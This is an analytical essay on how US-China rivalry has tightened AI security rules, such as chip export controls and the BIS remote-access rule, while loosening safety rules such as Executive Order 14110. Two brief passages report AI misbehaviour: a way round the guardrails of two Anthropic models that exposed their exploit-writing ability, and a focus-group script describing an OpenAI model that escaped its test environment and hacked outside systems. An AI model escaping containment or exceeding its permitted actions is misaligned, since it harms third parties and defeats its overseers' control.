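# Tighter AI Security Rules and Looser AI Safety Rules Under Geopolitical Rivalry

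## Safety rules, security rules and two ideas of a race

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to protect their own people from systems that fail or are misused, and to keep the technology away from hostile states. Since 2022, competition between the United States and China has put pressure on both kinds of rule, often in opposite directions.

Two US government decisions in early 2025 show the pattern. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main federal order on AI safety, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Biden's order required large AI laboratories to report to the government, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, and included protections for workers and consumers, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive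 Orders and Actions* (2025) revokes it in one line of a list of 78 orders and memoranda, and gives no reason specific to AI.

Less than three months later, the same administration told the chipmaker Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 processor to China. The H20 was the most advanced chip Nvidia could still sell there, and the company estimated that the restriction would cost it $5.5 billion (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the shipment limits by using American chips remotely in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. The law firm Morrison Foerster,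 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), writes that the controls have expanded steadily since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

Vice President J.D. Vance took both positions in a speech in Paris in February 2025. He said that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft and to block adversaries' access to it. The two positions seem contradictory only if all AI rules are treated as the same kind of rule. Steptoe, another law firm, quoted the speech soon afterwards and warned its clients not to mistake the retreat from safety for a retreat from AI regulation in general.

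### What the rules act on

A modern AI model is stored as a file of numbers called model weights. Training starts with numbers that do nothing useful. Computers run enormous amounts of text or other data through them and repeatedly make small adjustments until the output is good. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so anyone who obtains a leading model's weights can run it without paying the high cost of training it. Some companies publish their weights, while others keep them closed and let customers use the model only through the company's own servers.

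A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Models lose the label as newer ones overtake them, which makes the term hard to define in law.

Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation that a set of chips can do in a given time. Developers need it both to train a model and to answer users' questions, a step that engineers call inference. A chip may be better at one than the other. Nellis and Freifeld explained that the H20 trained models more slowly than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere but was competitive at inference, and that it exchanged data with memory and other chips very fast. US officials restricted the H20 because they saw a risk that Chinese buyers would use this speed to link many of the chips into a supercomputer.

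An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or persons. Officials can grant licences freely, weigh each application, or refuse by default, so an export control is not necessarily a ban.

### Whom does the rule protect, and from whom?

Those two questions divide most AI rules into safety rules and security rules. A safety rule is meant to stop an AI system or its maker from harming users or the public, by accident or through misuse. A security rule is meant to stop a hostile state or other adversary from gaining AI technology, knowledge or influence. Executive Order 14110 consisted largely of safety rules, while the licence requirement for the H20 is a security rule.

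The questions adapt an older argument from the study of international relations. Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, complained that specialists in military affairs had used the word as "a banner to be flown, a label to be applied" and had seldom defined it. Baldwin defined security as a low probability of damage to acquired values, meaning things that someone already has and cares about. To make the word useful, Baldwin argued, a speaker has to add whose security is at stake, for which values, and against which threats. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include earthquakes, so a building code counts as a security measure, and by the same reasoning so would a rule against faulty AI. The second question therefore matters a great deal for AI law, which has to distinguish safety rules from security rules mainly by the source of the threat.

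Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "safety" for dealing with unintended harm and "security" for dealing with deliberate attack. Its example is a message sent over a wire. If noise may garble the message, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the recipient recomputes and compares. But an intruder who rewrites the message can also compute a new checksum, so protecting against intruders requires a code that depends on a secret key.

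This is the right distinction for someone choosing between technical defences, but it works badly for laws. Lin and colleagues define AI security as an AI system's resilience to attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Refusing to ship chips to China does not make any AI system more resilient, so the classification would leave out the most important security rules of the period.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points to another difference between safety and security. Safety engineers can stop, at least for a while, once society tolerates the remaining risk, but people defending against an adversary who adapts have to keep working. The chip controls partly support this, although in that case the seller adapted rather than the adversary. After the first limits took effect, Nvidia designed chips that came as close to them as possible, and the US government then restricted the H20 as well.

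Official names are a poor guide to whether work concerns safety or security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on national security and crime. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that it would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", according to Siddharth Yadav's commentary for the think tank ORF Middle East. But checking whether a model would help a fraudster is still safety work, because it protects the public from misuse.

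### Three hard cases

Suppose a law requires companies to test, before releasing a model, whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. The harm would be deliberate, so a definition based on intent would tend to class the test as a security rule. Lin and colleagues treat misuse as a borderline case, and they note that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counted malicious use under safety. By the two questions, the test is a safety rule, because it protects the public and the danger lies in a product that the maker would otherwise release to everybody, including people who want to build such a weapon. It would become a security rule if officials ran it to learn what a hostile state could do with the model and then restricted only foreign access, even though the laboratory work could be the same.

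A duty to guard model weights against theft is a security rule, because the danger comes from a thief, possibly one working for a foreign government. The rule also protects the public, since a thief can run the model without the maker's safeguards, but it does so only by stopping the thief.

In practice, a safety fault can lead to a security rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US letter that required a licence before any export of two Anthropic AI models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person worldwide. Reports traced the letter to the discovery of a way round the models' guardrails that gave access to their ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. The licence requirement depended on the recipient's nationality, even though the fault mattered to everyone an attacker might target, at home or abroad.

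A ban on a foreign chatbot is the hardest of the three to classify, because it protects ordinary users, as a safety rule would. Yadav cites Western calls to ban R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on security grounds. He points out that people can run R1 on their own machines without sending data across a border, and he sees such calls as the beginnings of a trade barrier. The ban is a safety rule if it would also cover a domestic chatbot with the same faults. If it covers only the Chinese product, officials are guarding against the state behind it, and the ban is a security rule even when ministers defend it as protection for users. The ban may also have a commercial motive, which neither label captures.

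### Four ways to tighten or loosen a rule

A government can make a rule stricter or looser by changing its coverage, its demands, its binding force or its enforcement. Coverage is which people, products and places the rule applies to, and BIS widened it when it began requiring a licence for the H20. Demands are what those people must do or show. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed these for the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sellers to China still needed a licence but had a better chance of getting one. Binding force is whether compliance is legally required. Companies must comply with the European Union's AI Act, but the pledge that many governments signed at the 2025 Paris summit is voluntary. Enforcement is what officials do about breaches.

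Safety rules and security rules can move in opposite directions, as one episode in chip policy shows. In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for sending advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which made the controls, on paper, the tightest they had ever been. It extended licensing for the most advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights of certain closed models (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). It also absorbed part of the 2023 requirement, according to Crowell & Moring (2026).

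Four months later the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, as BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Exporters could no longer tell whether the older 2023 requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's high-end Blackwell processors without a licence. BIS did not issue guidance to settle the question until 31 May 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained to clients that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout, although practice had been looser than the regulations for a year.

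### Race to the bottom and arms race

In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions lower their standards in turn, each to avoid losing business or advantage to the others. The textbook case is American company law. In 1890 New Jersey offered firms a cheap and permissive charter, and Delaware copied the idea to attract firms. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that governments will cut safety rules after a competitor has cut its own, and that their rules will converge at a low level.

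If governments cared only about keeping business, we would also expect weaker export controls, because chip controls cost domestic companies sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long complained that the controls shut American firms out of the Chinese market and encourage Chinese alternatives, as Fortune (2025) reported. His complaint should have persuaded such governments early on.

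An arms race is a build-up of military power by rival states in response to one another. Each state cares about its position relative to the other, so it may accept losses to its own firms if the rival loses more. For AI, this suggests that states will tighten controls on chips, model weights and know-how as their rivals advance, and that the rivals will respond with countermeasures. It also suggests that officials will drop safety rules they think slow the build-up and keep those they think help it.

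*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leaders everywhere profess support for responsible AI, but that the language of an arms race leads them to postpone or weaken concrete limits. The language could have this effect even if no arms race in the strict sense were under way.

Both theories predict looser safety rules, so the revocation of Executive Order 14110 does not help decide between them. The chip controls are better evidence, because a race to the bottom should have weakened them. Some safety laws grew stricter during the same years, which is hard to explain under either theory.

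### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States tightens controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. | *Sovereign by necessity?* |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI. | White House |
| 17 November 2023 | BIS introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. | Crowell & Moring; Greenberg Traurig |
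| 13 January 2025 | BIS releases the AI Diffusion Rule. | Trade Compliance Resource Hub |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. | White House |
| February 2025 | The first compliance deadline of the EU's AI Act takes effect; Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. | ORF Middle East |
| 15 April 2025 | The Commerce Department announces licence requirements for exports of the Nvidia H20, the AMD MI308 and equivalent chips. | Nellis and Freifeld |
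| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and issues new guidance on Chinese chips and on diversion. | BIS |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes its rule moving H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review. | BIS |
| 19 November 2026 | The BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect; it also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. | Morrison Foerster |

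## Why rivalry favours rules that burden the rival

Export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, and a duty to test models before release requires American AI laboratories to spend time and money. A government that considered only its own gains would treat these two burdens alike, but one that measures itself against China also considers how much each rule burdens China. Losing access to the best chips hurts Chinese developers, while an American testing duty does not affect them.

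Political scientists say that states seek relative gains when they measure advantage against a rival's position, not just by their own benefit. They worked out the implications around 1990 in a debate about international cooperation.

### The debate over relative gains

*Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) disputes the view that international institutions can bring states to cooperate. It argues that no authority can enforce promises between states, so they distrust one another and each depends for its security on its strength relative to the others. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes Grieco's claim that states aim above all "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". A state may therefore reject a deal that would make it richer if its partner would gain more.

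Grieco also put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Lieshout gives the example of a deal worth 25 units to a state and 60 to its partner. With k at 0.7, the state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it only just accepts. With k at 0.8, the value would be −3 and the state would refuse. Lieshout uses the example to criticise Grieco, whose verbal argument implied that the state would refuse in both cases. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignored the status quo. A state facing destruction will join an alliance that benefits its partner more, since the alternative is worse.

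Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative position can obstruct cooperation between two states but matters much less among several. With several competitors, a state that gives up a profitable deal to hold back one of them falls behind the rest. American officials usually describe AI as a contest between two countries, the case in which relative position matters most in Snidal's analysis.

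Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face. A later essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), compares this reasoning to economics. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and they explain its behaviour by the market it is in. Similarly, a state's concern with relative gains should be explained by its circumstances, such as whether attackers have an advantage over defenders. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about their position.

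Powell's point is useful for understanding AI rivalry because officials disagree about what kind of contest they are in. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that senior Biden officials came to fear that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would gain lasting dominance. If the contest has only one round, even a small lead is worth a large sacrifice. Several of President Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", described winning as a world that runs on American technology, which would make selling chips abroad part of the contest. Either belief could be wrong about China. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI.

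### A small model with invented numbers

Grieco's formula concerned deals between states, but with a small change it also fits rules that one government makes alone. Suppose a government values a rule at

U = B − (1 + λ)c + λd

where B is the benefit to its own public, c is the cost to its own AI sector, d is the cost to the rival, and λ (lambda) is the weight it puts on relative position. All three amounts are differences from having no rule, which meets Lieshout's objection about the status quo.

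The government adds the net benefit at home, B − c, to λ(d − c), where d − c is the change in its AI sector's position relative to the rival's. Collecting the terms gives the expression above, and the government adopts the rule if U is greater than zero.

When λ rises by one, U changes by d − c. More rivalry therefore strengthens the case for a rule only if the rule burdens the rival more than it burdens the home AI sector, whatever the value of B. A large public benefit can still be enough to get a rule adopted, but rivalry does not increase the weight on that benefit.

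| Rule | B | c | d | U | The government adopts it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip control | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3λ − 2 | λ is above 2/3 |
| Domestic testing duty | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 − 2λ | λ is below 1/2 |
| Rule that costs both sides the same | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | always |
| Chip control with more lost sales | 0 | 4 | 5 | λ − 4 | λ is above 4 |
| Chip control with very heavy lost sales | 0 | 6 | 5 | −6 − λ | never |
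| Testing duty after a visible accident | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 − 2λ | λ is below 2 |

The numbers are only illustrative. With the values in the first two rows, a government that ignores relative position adopts the testing duty but not the chip control. Once λ passes 1/2, it drops the duty, even though its public would still gain 3 at a cost of 2. It then has neither rule until λ passes 2/3, when it adopts the chip control, which brings its public no direct benefit.

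The results change if chipmakers lose more sales. Increasing c from 2 to 4 raises the threshold for the chip control from 2/3 to 4, so only a government that puts very heavy weight on rivalry would adopt it. If c exceeds d, no amount of rivalry can justify the control, and more rivalry makes it less attractive. Huang complains that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives, and Sacks has made the same argument, according to Transformer. In the model, their argument would mean that c is larger than it looks and that d will shrink as Chinese chipmakers improve. Retaliation would also raise c.

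If a visible accident raises the benefit of the testing duty, B, from 3 to 6, the duty remains worthwhile until λ reaches 2. At λ = 1, the chip control is worthwhile under the original numbers and the testing duty is not. With lost sales of 4 and a benefit of 6, the result is reversed.

Focus groups suggest how an accident could affect B. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how groups of conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk in July and August 2026, using dials to record their responses. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, and convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second described an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging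 Face, and the danger seemed real to both groups. The firm did not randomise the scripts, and it also changed other passages between them. Participants had already supported all six proposed rules in the first round, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the story affected how seriously they took the danger more than which rules they wanted.

Some conservative men in these groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. The two views are consistent because λ drops out when a rule burdens both sides equally, so only B and c matter (third row of the table).

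This argument assumes that B stays outside the comparison with the rival. If officials counted public safety as part of national strength, B would enter the relative term, and the formula would become U = (1 + λ)(B − c) + λd. The value of the testing duty would then be 1 + λ, and rivalry would strengthen the case for it. Officials who come to see a safety fault as a military or intelligence weakness may therefore ask for tests they had opposed as a burden.

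### Who bears the cost, and who can complain

The incidence of a rule refers to who ultimately bears its burden, which may not be the party with the legal duty to comply. An export control on chips legally binds only the American exporter, but Chinese developers have to do without the chips or find substitutes. The burden within the United States is also very uneven, because the exporter loses revenue while American companies that need the same chips may find them easier to buy. Nvidia opposes the controls, while Anthropic, which uses advanced chips but does not sell them, has called for tighter ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives national security as the reason, and the controls also cost his company much less than they cost Nvidia.

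A testing duty falls first on AI laboratories, which may pass some of the burden on to customers through higher prices or later releases. A foreign laboratory that does not sell in the country bears none of it. If the laboratory does sell there and the duty covers every seller, d is above zero, which gives governments with large markets more room to regulate.

The groups burdened by these rules also differ in political power. Chinese developers cannot vote in American elections, while the American companies that would bear c have lobbyists and can finance campaigns. The public, who would receive B, can vote, but each person gains little from any single rule and few will follow its progress. In American politics, c may therefore count for more than B even without a foreign rival.

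Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Amazon spent $17.89 million on lobbying that year. Nvidia spent less, $4.9 million, but this was seven times its 2024 budget, as *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports, and the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. This fits the idea that a domestic company will fight a security rule if it bears the cost, but the timing alone does not show that lobbying caused the reversal.

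Lobbying spending continued to rise in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found from federal disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

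That is an exaggeration, and POGO itself notes that some companies favour more oversight. In the second quarter Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns for political reform, found that Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Anthropic, which favours chip controls, therefore outspent Nvidia, which opposed them. These totals cover all of each company's lobbying, so they don't show how much went into fighting safety rules.

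Campaign spending is larger and more clearly one-sided. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), which raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", Transformer reports. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, buys advertisements supporting federal rather than state regulation and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

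### What officials can do without Congress

Legal authority is another reason security rules move faster. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the executive branch broad power over exports, so officials can require a licence without a new law. A general duty on American companies to test models before selling them at home would normally need a new law. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of which aim at "mitigating harms", according to an American Action Forum count cited by POGO. Each would have to pass both chambers, and before the 2024 election the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that Republicans would not support any meaningful AI regulation, in order to preserve American technological dominance (Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*).

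Events in June 2026 showed the difference in speed. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit new models for a 30-day review. Ten days later, after Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury secretary, the White House imposed the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both measures responded to concern about powerful models, but only the export controls, which required a licence, were compulsory. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, describes executives who found this improvised regime more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

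Discretion also makes security rules easy to relax. Two weeks after imposing the controls, the administration allowed Anthropic to share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, while Fable 5 remained blocked without explanation. BIS had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule just as easily. Given this asymmetry, security rules are likely to change quickly, in either direction, while safety statutes change slowly.

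A president can also make some safety rules by executive order, as Biden did, but a successor can revoke them just as quickly. A law requiring testing would be harder to pass but also much harder to repeal.

Official discretion can also discourage lobbying. Industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid to press the White House for clarity because it might respond with export controls or other retaliation. One adviser said that companies were "walking on eggshells". A company that would publicly fight a bill may keep quiet when an official can decide at short notice whether it may sell its product.

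### Does "beat China" work as an argument?

Companies have cited competition with China to oppose domestic rules for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website financed by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of requests that include looser copyright rules. Transformer, which collected these examples, discloses that its main funder also financed think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China.

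Blaming a foreign rival is easy partly because the rival cannot answer in a domestic debate, and partly because voters cannot check how far ahead it is. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Chinese version of the argument from the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese AI companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

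Most Americans care about the AI contest with China. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). By June 2026, 22% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead.

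But voters can care about leadership and still support safety rules. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result. Republicans were less favourable than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, a majority also wanted to slow China's AI development, so voters tend to support both kinds of rule.

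Polls by interested groups have found similar results. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, found in June 2024 that 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China (TIME). A poll for a coalition of artists found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

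Polls record what people choose when given a trade-off, but to find out whether the China argument changes their minds, researchers have to show it to only some of them. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) did this for military AI. The researchers told all respondents that an AI arms race was beginning, then gave some of them one of three short news articles. One quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned of a catastrophic war, one quoting Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

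The article about staying ahead of China had little effect, though all respondents had already read about the arms race, which may have weakened it. The warning with Musk's quotation reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Answers to the questions about military investment and cooperation were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many people saw no conflict between the two.

*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* (2025) reports a later experiment in which reminding internet users in China of the technological conflict with the United States made them more willing to share their data. A sense of rivalry may therefore lower demand for at least one domestic protection, data privacy. The way researchers present AI can also change support for regulating it. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (*Perceptions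 of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation.

None of these experiments showed Americans the "beat China" argument and then measured their support for a safety rule. If the argument has blocked such rules, it probably did so by persuading lawmakers, but the evidence for that is mostly anecdotal. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour AI regulation change their position when he brings up China. However, he opposes regulation and is describing his own success in persuading them.

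### Ideology, money and party

Officials' dislike of regulation, as well as or instead of rivalry, may explain why safety rules became looser even as many security rules became tighter. Trump had promised before the election to repeal Biden's AI order, and he revoked it along with dozens of others, most of which had nothing to do with China. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation, and Sacks later said that R1 proved the decision right. But R1 cannot have caused a decision that Trump had announced months earlier. Dislike of regulation does not explain the chip controls, though, unless officials make an exception for national security.

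*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a public survey in seven countries, found that neither political ideology nor trust in government affected support for regulating AI, while people who saw AI as a high risk supported it more. An ideological explanation therefore has to rest on the views of politicians and their advisers, which may differ from those of their voters.

Industry money could explain why safety rules fell and why some chip controls later loosened, since both kinds of rule cost domestic companies money. Technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and several of his AI appointees came from technology investment or AI companies. Industry money is a much weaker explanation for why the Biden administration restricted chip exports against Nvidia's wishes, or why an administration with so many industry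 donors put export controls on American models. Policy may also influence spending, because companies spend more on lobbying when they expect regulation.

Party politics fits the timing best. The rivalry with China began before January 2025 and continued afterwards, yet the new administration dropped both the safety order and the AI Diffusion Rule soon after taking office that month. The Biden administration had justified chip controls with the same argument about China that the Trump administration used for deregulation. The model can account for this without changing λ. At λ = 1, an administration that puts the public benefit of testing at 6 will adopt both the testing duty and the chip control, while a successor that puts it at 3 will keep only the chip control. The chip control would then survive because of rivalry, while the testing duty would end because the parties view AI risk differently.

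Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the effect of rivalry from that of a general dislike of regulation. If rivalry matters, governments of either party should respond to a Chinese advance by loosening burdensome safety rules and keeping those that burden leading laboratories little. An administration that dislikes regulation in general would cut both kinds of rules, and would cut just as much in industries without a foreign rival. Countries with no leading AI company offer another comparison, because they have less of a position to defend.

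Rules that bind both sides equally would help test whether rivalry explains the pattern. A government motivated by rivalry would have no reason to oppose them, but companies would still object to the cost, and ideological opponents would still object to regulation. A lasting improvement in relations between Washington and Beijing would be another test. If rivalry is the cause, chip controls should weaken and testing duties should return, whereas industry influence would weaken the controls without bringing back the duties.

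For any of these tests, researchers would need to measure λ separately from the policies it is supposed to explain, for instance by using intelligence assessments or internal memoranda written before a decision. If they infer high rivalry from the existence of chip controls, the model will fit whatever governments do.

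## Export controls on chips and computing power

BIS has repeatedly changed the details of its chip controls since October 2022, and those details determine how much the controls cost American sellers and hurt Chinese developers. Moving one performance limit can determine whether a product worth billions of dollars a year needs a licence, and officials have both tightened and loosened the limits.

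### How a chip control works

BIS starts with a performance threshold, based mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and the multiplication makes the speeds comparable. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to *Chip Specifications*, a table kept by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

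A data-centre chip needs an export licence if its performance score is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 at almost ten times the lower threshold.

Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination. The most important list is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and the chip rules add Macau. BIS looks at ownership as well as geography, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country also needs a licence. Officials review applications either case by case or with a presumption of refusal.

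A factory in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and American law would not normally cover a Taiwanese product sold to a buyer elsewhere in Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the foreign direct product rule to apply American controls to foreign-made items if they were made with certain American technology or equipment. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods in December 2024. BIS also began to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

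Enforcement depends heavily on what companies know about their customers. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who knows or has reason to know of a violation must stop dealing in the item involved. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) points out that this exposes service providers as well as the chips' users to penalties. BIS can also inspect an item's intended destination and put foreign companies on the Entity List, which makes it hard for them to buy American technology. These powers don't reveal where a particular chip is now. Two bills introduced in Congress in May 2025, both called the Chip Security Act, would have required chips to verify their own location.

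### From the first rules to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules restricting the chips and chipmaking equipment that China could buy. The chip limits depended on both a chip's speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection test with one for performance density and said that the new rules reinforced the 2022 controls on chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the revised limits.

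Chinese companies could also get chips through third countries, by setting up subsidiaries there, rerouting orders or buying on the black market. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the Biden administration's answer, and it divided the world into three groups, which Steptoe set out in detail. The United States' closest allies in Europe and East Asia, 18 of them, were largely exempt. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained under the existing restrictions. Most American trading partners fell into a middle group with quotas:

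| Buyer in the middle group | Limit, in H100s or equivalent |
|---|---|
| One company, without a licence | 1,700 |
| One country, without special authorisation | 50,000 until 2027 |
| One authorised data-centre company, per country | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |

The last of these limits was meant to keep data centres in the middle group at least a year behind what the leading models needed. The rule also barred trusted cloud companies from putting more than 7% of their computing power in any one middle-group country, and required the American ones to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

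The rule would therefore have cost American chipmakers and cloud companies sales in dozens of countries that were not rivals. Critics warned that it would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers, and Poland and Israel resented being put in the middle group. In May 2025, a few days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration abandoned the rule and promised a much simpler replacement.

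A series of deals followed. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates had accepted security conditions, including removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and had promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

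BIS then drafted a similar general rule. According to Fudan University's description of the leaked draft, purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced light review. For purchases of more than 200,000, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views, and the administration withdrew it in March 2026. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, suspected that the real purpose of such broad licensing was to gain leverage over allies. A worldwide licence requirement would be useful for that regardless of its effect on China.

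### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent remote access to chips that it could not import. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS repeated this view in 2014. A customer in Shanghai could therefore use a chip in Malaysia without the licence needed to export the same chip to Shanghai.

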